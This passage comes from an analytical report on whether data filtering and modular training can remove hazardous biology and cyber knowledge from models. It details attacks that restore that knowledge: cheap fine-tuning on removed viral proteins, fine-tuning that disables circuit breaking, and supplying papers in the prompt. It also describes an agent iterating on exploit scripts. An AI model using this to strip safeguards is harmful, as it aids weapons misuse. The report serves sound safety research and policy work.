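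A simpler method, which trains the core on filtered data and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each domain, did as well as GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better when the team removed half the labels. With its modules deleted, its compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for the adapters, which both had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. Its advantage when labels are missing is probably the best reason for a developer with an imperfect classifier to prefer it to a filter.

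### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for each larger model. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap.

Part of the second trend comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had about half a million tokens, equal to more than a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each domain but only about 0.2% of the largest model's, so one would expect the attack to achieve less against the largest model.

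The first trend is also less reassuring for a regulator because, as Roland and colleagues point out, bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size, so it doesn't show whether the model is below a capability threshold, which is a fixed level of danger. A much larger model could lose most of what it would have known about virology and still be above the threshold, because it reasons better and knows more general biology.

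### Deleting only what the rule names

With four modules, each either kept or deleted, one GRAM run can yield 2⁴ = 16 versions. This suits a domain-specific requirement. The developer in the earlier example, whose model crosses only the biology threshold, could train once, test the full model in every domain, delete the virology module and publish the rest. If its next model also crossed the cybersecurity threshold, the developer would delete that module too. By contrast, a developer that filters training data has to guess before training which thresholds the model will cross, and a cautious one would filter data for every domain where the model might cross one.

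The full version, with every module switched on, can also stand in for the unprotected twin, which a developer that filters its training data would have to train separately. It is a good substitute for virology in the 800-million-parameter model, where switching on the virology module brought the compute ratio to about 0.98. But in the strictest setting of Shilov and colleagues, the full version would understate what an ordinary model could do, and the developer might wrongly conclude that no threshold applied.

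The developer has to delete the module's weights from the published file, because anyone could switch a dormant module back on. The developer also has to guard any copy it keeps, because someone who obtained that copy could put the module back into the public version without any training. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters and takes up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

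Publishing more than one version creates a similar problem, because downloaders could get every module that any public version contains. Suppose a developer releases a general-use version without the virology module and a version for biologists without the cybersecurity module. The two share a core, so a downloader could copy the virology module from the second into the first.

Modules are much less useful to a developer under the whole-model requirement. Deleting a module removes what the model learned from a set of documents, but it does not protect a behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as refusing to help with fraud. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer, and in the same statement asked for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks. Cyber and biological risks at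 least correspond to subjects that a classifier can look for, but it is hard to say which documents would belong in a module for alignment problems.

### Scale, fine-tuning and overlapping domains

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the team trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. The team measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether the models could help anyone in a laboratory. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

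Developers also fine-tune a model extensively between pretraining and release, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) provides some evidence from larger models with a method called REX. It works on finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. REX compares how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and copies the experts most skewed towards hazardous text. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, then deletes the copies. A light round of RMU then reduces the hazardous knowledge that remains. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning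 on 250 million tokens, it rose to 42.8%, while the score with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

In Jin and colleagues' procedure, however, the developer restores the deleted experts during this fine-tuning, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and removes them again afterwards. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the public version does not have these experts. The result is encouraging about a developer's own fine-tuning before release, but it gives a regulator little evidence about tampering after release.

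The half-labelled test is also limited because its missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as lecture notes or text in another language. The "California" result suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples, but how far it would extend in a hazard domain is unknown.

Virology, nuclear physics and Lisp overlap little, so they are easier to separate than many real hazards. Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon is ordinary biology, which the core learns from general text and retains after the module is deleted. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, clean separation may be impossible with any method. This problem is acute in cybersecurity, and their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, not working attack code.

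Some abilities require several modules. Designing a pathogen with specialised software, for example, takes both virology and programming. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules together, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with that combination. Adding the LoRA adapters together worsened the model's performance in every domain. But the team tested each domain's text separately and set no task that required two domains. Two modules that each look safe when tested alone could together take a model over a threshold, so a developer would have to test the exact combination it plans to publish.

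## What it costs to teach the removed knowledge back

Whether removing virology from a model satisfies the domain-specific requirement depends on how much computation, data and money it takes to restore that knowledge. Most tests so far have measured attacks in steps or tokens. A regulator choosing the budget *B* also needs prices, and the most detailed ones come from models trained on proteins instead of text.

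### Filtering viruses out of protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by guessing hidden letters. It can then help with questions such as whether a mutation would stop a protein from working. These models are small, and developers usually publish their weights. Some developers already filter the training data. ESM3-open, for example, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

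In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions tested how well this works and how long it lasts. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model, and trained versions from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every version saw about 315 billion tokens. The full training set had 49.5 million proteins, and each of the team's four filters removed everything that the narrower ones did:

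| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any animal, plant or other eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, the team had the budget to train only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters. The next table shows how removing all viruses from the training data affected performance on viral proteins. The first measure is the model's error in guessing hidden letters. The second is how well its predictions about mutations correlate with laboratory measurements.

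| Parameters | Rise in error | Change in correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The effect grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, the two gained almost the same amount. Filtering never changed the error on non-viral proteins by more than 0.008. In a third test, on predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on the others.

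These averages hide big differences between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's rise in error, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. On the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018. The unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at any other family, so its performance there had further to fall. A good average could therefore mislead a regulator who is worried about one family.

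Removing more data helped, but less than proportionally. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

### Recovery for under $80

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins for up to 5,000 steps. They counted an ability as recovered once the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked only at intervals, so most of the compute and price figures are ranges. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The prices assume an Nvidia H100 processor that rents for $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its peak speed.

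| Parameters | Guessing hidden letters | Price | Predicting mutations | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | under 0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

The most expensive recovery in the study cost $47 to $79. Because retroviruses accounted for most of the damage, the team also repeated the fine-tuning without them, and performance on the other virus families recovered at a similar cost. A few individual abilities recovered less than the average. After fine-tuning, each model scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two of 45 mutation tests, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

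Recovering the viral knowledge made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which would matter little to an attacker interested only in viruses. At 650 million parameters, the error on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. That is more than filtering had changed it, but less than a tenth of the viral gap that the fine-tuning closed.

The filter clearly fails the domain-specific requirement. Fine-tuning brought the filtered model back to about the level of its unfiltered counterpart, so if *B* includes $80 of computing and the removed proteins, a filter alone would not keep the model below a threshold that the counterpart crosses. But the team didn't measure danger directly, and nobody has worked out how these scores translate into biological risk. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. Longer training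 would probably have widened the gap that filtering leaves. They also tried only one kind of attack, and others may be cheaper.

### Adapting a filtered protein model

The same study compares a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart after identical fine-tuning for a realistic task, a test that is missing for language models. The team trained LoRA adapters for the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested them on proteins outside the training set.

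After training on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements, the filtered model finished 0.063 below the unfiltered one on viral proteins and 0.010 below it on non-viral proteins, where the difference could easily be due to chance. The adaptability gap *g_t* was close to zero outside the removed domain, as supporters of domain-specific rules would hope. The recovered model ended within 0.005 of the unfiltered one on both kinds of protein, so it had regained the ability to learn this task in addition to its old scores.

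Training on non-viral measurements alone also raised the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles recovered no biology knowledge. The difference is probably that skill at ranking mutations carries over from one protein to another, while facts about virology do not. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead, but under a fixed threshold, the filtered model's increase matters regardless of that gap. A company could move a filtered model towards the threshold without using any data from the hazard domain.

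### Fifty or two hundred dollars for *Deep Ignorance*

The protein team also estimated the cost of the main attack in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The protein team assumed this covered all four runs, or 34 processor-hours in total, with close to 10 for one run that changes every weight. At $5 per processor-hour, that run costs about $50, and the team says undoing the safeguard costs under $100.

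A higher estimate of about $200 has also circulated. At the same hourly price, 34 processor-hours cost $170, so the $200 figure roughly matches the cost of all four runs. It would also fit a single run if each run had taken 17 hours. A rough calculation supports the lower price, since training 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or around 10 hours at the speed the protein team assumed. An attacker needs only one successful run, but finding settings that work may take several.

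Both figures are the cost of running an attack that did not fully restore the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores to the unfiltered model's level. Full recovery would cost more, but nobody has measured how much.

The 3-billion-parameter protein model did recover fully with not much more computation, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. The training data may explain much of the difference. The protein team trained its model on every viral protein that the filters had removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 24,453 papers, while their strong filter had removed roughly 34 million web documents. Most of those documents were probably harmless, but some would have taught the unfiltered model background biology needed to understand the papers.

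### Is data the real bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a lot. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware and code to run thousands more. They argue that good training data will be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's developers reported that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, from which O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If the data cost $20,000, the $50 of computing would be about 0.25% of the total.

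The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, though. It may be too high, because it covers expert-written questions as well as documents, and WMDP includes chemistry and cybersecurity. But dangerous material may be much harder to obtain than WMDP's harmless stand-ins. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects how well the fine-tuning works.

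For protein models the argument mostly fails, because the relevant sequences are largely public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* leaves the cost of data out of its estimates for this reason, but cautions that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. One result does support the idea that data matters. When a narrower filter removed only some virus families, the models got worse mainly at those families, and training on other viruses did little to make up for it. The paper concludes that controlling access to data could be a useful safeguard alongside filtering.

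Unlike computing, data is also something an attacker has to pay for only once. After one group has built a good dataset, it can share copies for free, and the next group needs only the $50 for computing. A recovered model's weights can also be shared for free. Some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all, but that barrier gets lower as AI systems do more of the programming.

A rule therefore has to specify the data in *B* as well as the money. The protein results suggest that a filter could fail for very little money if the tester gets everything the filter removed. The same filter might pass if the tester gets only the data a small group could plausibly collect, and someone has to judge what that would include.

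### Does the cost grow with the model?

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most. A simple way to extrapolate is a power law:

> *C* = *C₀* × (*N* / *N₀*)*ᵏ*

Here *C₀* is the known recovery cost for a model with *N₀* parameters, *C* is the cost for a model with *N* parameters, and the exponent *k* determines how fast the cost grows with model size. The computation needed to process one token is roughly proportional to model size, so *k* is about 1 if large and small models need the same number of tokens, higher if large models need more, and lower if they need fewer.

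If recovery costs $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters and *k* is 1, it costs $20,000 for a model with 700 billion. If computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, that price falls to about $7,300 after three years. If better training methods also cut the computation to a third every year, it falls to $270. Keeping the price above $10,000 for the full three years would require a *k* of at least 1.07 in the first case and 1.78 in the second. Starting from $50 instead of $200 raises those figures to about 1.4 and 2.1. The second case may be too pessimistic, because many improvements in training help people who build new models more than people who fine-tune an old one.

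Two recent studies make it possible to estimate *k* for small models. The protein figures below are for guessing hidden letters. The text figures come from Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments.

| Models | Safeguard | Tokens to recover, smaller model | Tokens to recover, larger model | Implied *k* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein, 150 to 650 million | Filtering | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.92–1.05 billion | 1.5–1.9 |
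| Protein, 650 million to 3 billion | Filtering | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.7–1.2 |
| Text, 113 million to 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 0.9 |
| Text, 113 million to 1.03 billion | Filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 1.8 |

Recovery took more compute as model size increased in every row. For filtering alone, most of the increase came from larger models using more compute per token. Only the first increase in size among the protein models clearly required more tokens. The protein team had expected larger models to need fewer. Their larger models learned faster per training step but started further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and up to 650 million parameters the wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

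Suppression during pretraining looks better, because its exponent is close to the one needed in the harsher case above. But the cost starts from a tiny base: at the protein team's rates, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens costs less than five cents. Glarou and Jaggi also say they don't know whether the trend would continue in larger models or hold for knowledge that is actually dangerous. The exponent comes from a ninefold range of model sizes, so it is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

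### The apparent conflict with earlier results

The protein team found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of their original training, which it says contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding that larger filtered models needed less.

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams divided the number of tokens needed for recovery by different amounts of pretraining data. Rathi and Radford increased the pretraining data in proportion to model size, which is the usual way to get the most from a given amount of computing. The protein team used 315 billion tokens at every size. If a model four times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover, the share triples in the protein setup. In Rathi and Radford's, it falls by a quarter because the pretraining data has also quadrupled. Similarly, the largest suppressed model in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments needed over five times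 as many tokens as the smallest, but a smaller share of its pretraining data.

An attacker pays for the total computation used, so a rule is better based on that absolute cost than on its share of the original training. Some of the conflict may still be real, because document filtering in the text models showed no rise in tokens. Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse at very large sizes, if models become able to learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter misses.

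### Training from scratch sets the ceiling

Nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without one, so the cost of training sets a ceiling on the cost of removal. One of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 15,600 H100-hours to train, or roughly $62,000 at $4 an hour. A $50 attack is less than 0.1% of that. For the largest protein model, recovery took between 0.25% and 0.42% of the tokens used in pretraining. In principle, then, safeguards could become hundreds of times more expensive to remove before reaching the ceiling.

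An attacker probably won't have to spend as much as it would cost to train the whole model again. An attacker who wants help in one field doesn't need the model's other abilities, and may be able to train a smaller model on less data. If another developer has already published a similar model without a filter, the attacker can download that one.

The ceiling also falls over time. Under the two assumptions used above, the $62,000 model would cost about $23,000 to train after three years, or about $850 if methods also improve quickly. Even a perfect filter could not protect a model of that size for long. A model that costs $100 million to train today would still cost at least $1.3 million in three years, so a safeguard could still make recovery expensive, provided that the recovery cost does grow with model size.

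## Dangerous help from retrieved documents and general reasoning

The prices above are for putting knowledge back into a model's weights. Someone who wants help with one project could skip that step and give the model the relevant papers. A language model can use any text in its context, including the prompt, attached documents and search results, even on a subject that was absent from its training data. A model that reasons well might also infer some of the missing material from the general science it retains.

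How much this matters depends on what kind of help is dangerous. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that most of the ways AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve slow processes and repeated interactions with the model, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company therefore did not design its safeguards to stop people looking up single, commonly available facts. The main threat in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a non-expert who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Helping such a person involves a lot of interpreting results, choosing between methods and working out why a step failed. A model trained on filtered data can still learn much of that skill from the other science in that data.

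### The open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous biology that the models had not learned. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the collection used in their main fine-tuning attack and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to have a single answer that an expert would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the exam both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

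The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, did not, even though they were given the answer. Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, while circuit breaking disrupts its processing of hazardous biology text from any source.

The team then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models and also giving them the abstracts. None of the defences stopped the combined attack, even when filtering and circuit breaking were used together. This is probably because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and filtering had never stopped the models from using information in the text they were given. In the team's earlier tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. If a short fine-tuning run on such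 articles also works here, the attack could cost much less than the $50 estimated for relearning the subject. The attacker would need only the documents for the task, not a large hazardous dataset.

This exam tests an easy form of retrieval, though. The models received the right abstract every time, and it contained the whole answer. They didn't have to search, judge whether a source was reliable, combine several papers or turn a published result into a laboratory plan. With 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, they would probably have done those things badly. The result is good evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading about a subject, but it doesn't show how much practical help the model could then give.

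### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its protection against chemical and biological misuse. Wei acknowledged that a model without the dangerous knowledge would be safe even if someone stole its weights or tricked it into complying. But filtering out only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

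Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more research with tools instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic had also tried filtering, but it did not provide enough assurance. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations because it could update them quickly when someone found a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use.

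Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported more encouraging results in August 2025, but the two accounts are compatible. Chen's filter cut the model's margin above chance on a multiple-choice exam by a third, while Wei was discussing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A filter could noticeably lower the exam score and hardly change that ability. Chen's team had itself suggested measuring how much of the lost ability returns when the prompt includes the right material.

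A commenter on Wei's post gave a more specific account, saying that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, hoping to keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was the stricter set of safeguards, and its threshold was much like the lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy. The model did not end up conclusively below the threshold, and Anthropic supposedly found that getting later models below it would require removing too much science from the training data.

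Anthropic's documents confirm the outcome but not the attempt. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities in Opus 4 and was applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It gave the models search and research tools for its knowledge tests, so it was judging a model that could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite the system card among several documents in which developers mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data.

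Anthropic's list of deployment safeguards for Opus 4 does not include a data filter. The list in its February 2026 risk report doesn't either, although Anthropic redacted one item there for public safety. These omissions are only weak evidence against the comment, because data filtering happens long before deployment and a company might not list it as a deployment safeguard. The claim that Anthropic filtered Opus 4's data specifically to avoid the threshold remains unconfirmed.

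Even if the comment is accurate, Opus 4 doesn't show how much a filter can achieve. Anthropic has not released an unfiltered version of the model, if it ever trained one, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter made a large but insufficient difference or almost none.

### O'Brien's reply to Wei

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before changing his mind in either direction. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether its filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages. He also asked how much dangerous ability was lost compared with neighbouring knowledge, and whether the tests were textbook questions or longer, expert-designed tasks for models using tools.

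O'Brien asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, as his own team had. If it hadn't, Wei's estimate of the harm to science could be too high. In the same reply, O'Brien proposed separate general and restricted versions of a model, which would reduce the harm from broad filtering for a company that can control who gets which version.

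These replies address Wei's point about usefulness better than his point about tools. Better replacement data helps a model keep its knowledge of ordinary biology, but it doesn't stop the model from reading a virology paper.

Another participant argued that even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and harmed nothing else, a model could still find that knowledge on the web and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it in use, and a developer that could do either reliably would no longer need the filter.

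This argument works reasonably well for a company that hosts its own model. An open-weight developer can't monitor use, and fine-tuning removes the safety training, so the filter may be the only layer that takes an attacker any effort to defeat. O'Brien's reply similarly said that whether filtering is worth the loss to science is open to debate only for closed models, which have other protections.

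### Could an attacker search just as well alone?

In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of retrieval. They reasoned that an attacker who can connect a search tool to a model can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

In an earlier Anthropic trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use Claude's research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

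| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

These scores were far enough apart to suggest that search alone does not give people most of what a model could give them, although the groups were small and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. It decided that Opus 4 was too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3.

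The trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Claude could also use biology it had learned in training. A better test of retrieval would give one group a filtered model and another group the unfiltered version, with the same search tools for both. If the group with the filtered model still did far better than people searching without a model, most of the help would be coming from the model's skill at research.

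Other results for Opus 4 suggest that a model's practical ability can increase without a rise in its scores on knowledge questions. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on 18. Yet Opus 4 was substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 at two long virology tasks, which involved using tools to design a workflow and laboratory protocols. It scored 0.83 on one of them, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.8 as a sign that a model has reached the threshold. Human grading made the scores on the 33 questions unreliable, so the small drop means little, but there was no sign of an improvement like the one on the tasks.

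By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed his mind. In a new post he called filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing material or put it in the prompt, and he worried that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic. He also withdrew the argument in the footnote. He explained that when he wrote it in the summer of 2025, models didn't obviously help someone who already had the data or a search tool, and that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of the time. As a counterexample, he said that he knows how to code but still gets an enormous amount of help from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock.

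That example comes from software, where an agent can run its own experiments and see the results within minutes. An agent helping a biologist has to wait for a person to do the laboratory work. But the same reasoning applies to reading hundreds of papers, comparing their methods and keeping track of a long project. A person could in principle do all of this alone, but most novices wouldn't get far.

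O'Brien now thinks a robust solution would have to prevent a model both from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it in context. He thinks aggressive filtering might work for a while but will stop working as models improve. He believes developers can't solve the problem just by doing more of what they already know how to do, because the necessary science doesn't exist yet.

### Rederiving what the filter removed

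An attacker might not need the documents either. People developed every existing weapon from more general science, without a recipe to copy. A filtered model still knows a lot of that science. If it also reasons as well as the people who made the original discoveries, it could in principle repeat them, perhaps in response to a request that describes the desired effect without naming a weapon. The developer can't remove the reasoning ability or the underlying chemistry and biology without making the model much less useful for other tasks.

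One reader raised this objection when O'Brien announced *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, but conceded that models at the time were poor at such inventive work. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so that concession is less reassuring now.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A chemist can often work out a plausible route to a compound from general principles, but reasoning alone can't determine which mutations appeared in a particular animal experiment, because someone had to observe them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge partly because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. Many steps in laboratory work also depend on details that people discovered by trial and error. A model without those details could suggest ten reasonable options but not identify which one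 works, so its user would have to test them.

The experiments described in earlier sections provide some indirect evidence that larger models can't easily fill in what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective with scale, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins also widened with model size. If larger models could easily recover the missing material, the gap should have shrunk. But these models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests measured how well they predicted text or proteins. None of the tests required extended reasoning, which is where a large model would be most likely to recover missing material.

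The largest filtered protein model provided slight evidence to the contrary, as its predictions about viral mutations improved after fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone. However, ranking mutations is still far from inventing a weapon.

Wei's report that narrow filtering had small effects also fits the reconstruction argument, since a model that knows a lot of general biology might need little of the removed material. The result would fit equally well if the filter missed relevant documents, or if the tests depended mostly on ordinary laboratory knowledge that nobody tried to remove. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give an offline filtered model problems whose solutions appear only in the removed documents, and vary how long it can reason. If its performance steadily approached that of an otherwise identical unfiltered model as it reasoned longer, that would be direct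 evidence of reconstruction.

### How much protection remains?

A rough calculation shows how retrieval and reasoning together affect a filter. Suppose a project depends on a set of specific points. Let *k* be the share that the model knows from training, *r* the share of the unknown points that it finds in documents, and *q* the share of those still missing that it works out by reasoning. Then:

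> share covered = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

Filtering lowers *k*. The table uses invented figures, with *k* at 0.9 for the unfiltered model and 0.3 for the filtered one.

| Conditions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents, modest reasoning (*r* = 0, *q* = 0.2) | 92.0% | 44.0% | 48.0 points |
| Good search, modest reasoning (*r* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2) | 98.4% | 88.8% | 9.6 points |
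| Good search, better reasoning (*r* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5) | 99.0% | 93.0% | 6.0 points |

Search cuts the filter's effect from 48 percentage points to less than 10, but in every row the filtered model still lacks seven times as many points as the unfiltered one. If the project has 20 points, the filtered model in the middle row lacks about two, while the unfiltered model usually lacks none. Two gaps could make a novice fail if each one concerns a step that has to work.

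The calculation also assumes that both models search equally well. A filtered model might not recognise which paper matters or understand its terminology, which would lower its *r*. But an attacker can search again after each failure, and a good assistant would help them work out what to look for. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the project, so a regulator would have to test this.

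### What this does to each wording of the rule

A filtered model can still pass a domain-specific requirement worded in terms of knowledge, because reading a paper doesn't change its weights. But as models get better at research, passing gives less assurance that a model isn't dangerous, and the regulator wouldn't see this in closed-book exam results. A knowledge requirement makes most sense as a supplement, since it hinders people who have the model but can't find the right documents.

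The capability version covers retrieval and reasoning if the tester gives the model tools. The budget *B* then has to specify documents as well as computing and training data. Giving the model only the open web would represent the resources of an ordinary novice. A stricter test would add a searchable library of everything the developer filtered out, which would take far less work than training the model on it. If the tester also fine-tuned the model to comply and it still stayed below the threshold with the library, that would be strong evidence that the filter was enough.

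The threshold also needs a baseline. Anthropic judged Opus 4 against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, so a developer could not excuse the model's help by saying that the papers were already public. If the baseline moved each year to include the latest agents, almost any new open-weight model would seem to add little.

Filtering alone might satisfy the capability version for a weaker model, but is unlikely to for one that is very good at research. The developer of the stronger model would also need a safeguard that stops the model from working with hazardous documents and that survives fine-tuning. This requires a form of tamper-resistant training, which the domain-specific rule had seemed to let developers avoid. The safeguard would have to cover only one subject instead of every refusal, but the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance* defeated the versions that O'Brien's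 team tried.

Such a safeguard would also limit honest users. A vaccine researcher can supply some of the knowledge a filtered model lacks by giving it the relevant papers, without fine-tuning. A model that could not interpret those papers would be safer against an attacker with a search tool, but the researcher would lose this workaround.

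## Hazards that are hard to separate from useful ability

Most filtering experiments so far concern biology or medicine, and their results may not carry over to the other domains in which developers set thresholds. A domain-specific rule is easiest to meet when the dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents and that most users never need, because the developer can remove those facts without changing much else in the model. If the ability instead consists of skills used in ordinary work, removing it also makes the model worse at that work.

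Biology involves both rare facts and general skills, while hacking depends much more on skill. *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes how one AI agent typically attacks a flawed program. The agent inspects the program's structure, uses a debugger to find where it crashes, writes a Python script to exploit the crash, and revises the script after each test, sometimes for a hundred rounds or more. A programmer fixing the bug does many of the same things.

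### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative case in cybersecurity is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that Moonshot announced in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed during development that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and the final fine-tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

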